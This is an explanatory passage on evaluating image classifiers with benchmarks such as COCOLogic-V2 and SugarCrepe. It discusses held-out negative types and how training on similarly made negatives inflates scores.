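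A held-out type of negative is a fair test only if the classifier can still learn the condition it breaks from the remaining examples. If the training set for Double Serving had no pictures with a bottle, a cup and a pizza together, both "at least two" and "exactly two" would fit every label, and accepting a picture with all three would be a reasonable guess.

Testing on negatives made by a method not used in training also helps. Replaced and swapped words seemed to be different types of negatives, but the same style of automatic editing had left similar traces in both. An image classifier could be trained on edited images and tested on unedited photographs.

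A high score on a benchmark is no longer good evidence of a general ability once developers train on negatives made the same way. The older caption tests reached this point when models trained on matching negatives scored as well as people. SugarCrepe reached it soon after its release, because by 2024 a model could do very well on it but worse than the original CLIP on SugarCrepe++. COCOLogic-V2 could have the same problem, because its rules are public and anyone can use COCO's annotations to find more training photographs of each type. A score obtained that way would still show whether a classifier can learn these ten rules, which is enough for someone who needs one of them. Testing whether it tends to learn rules from ordinary data would require new rules, with negatives its developers had not prepared for.
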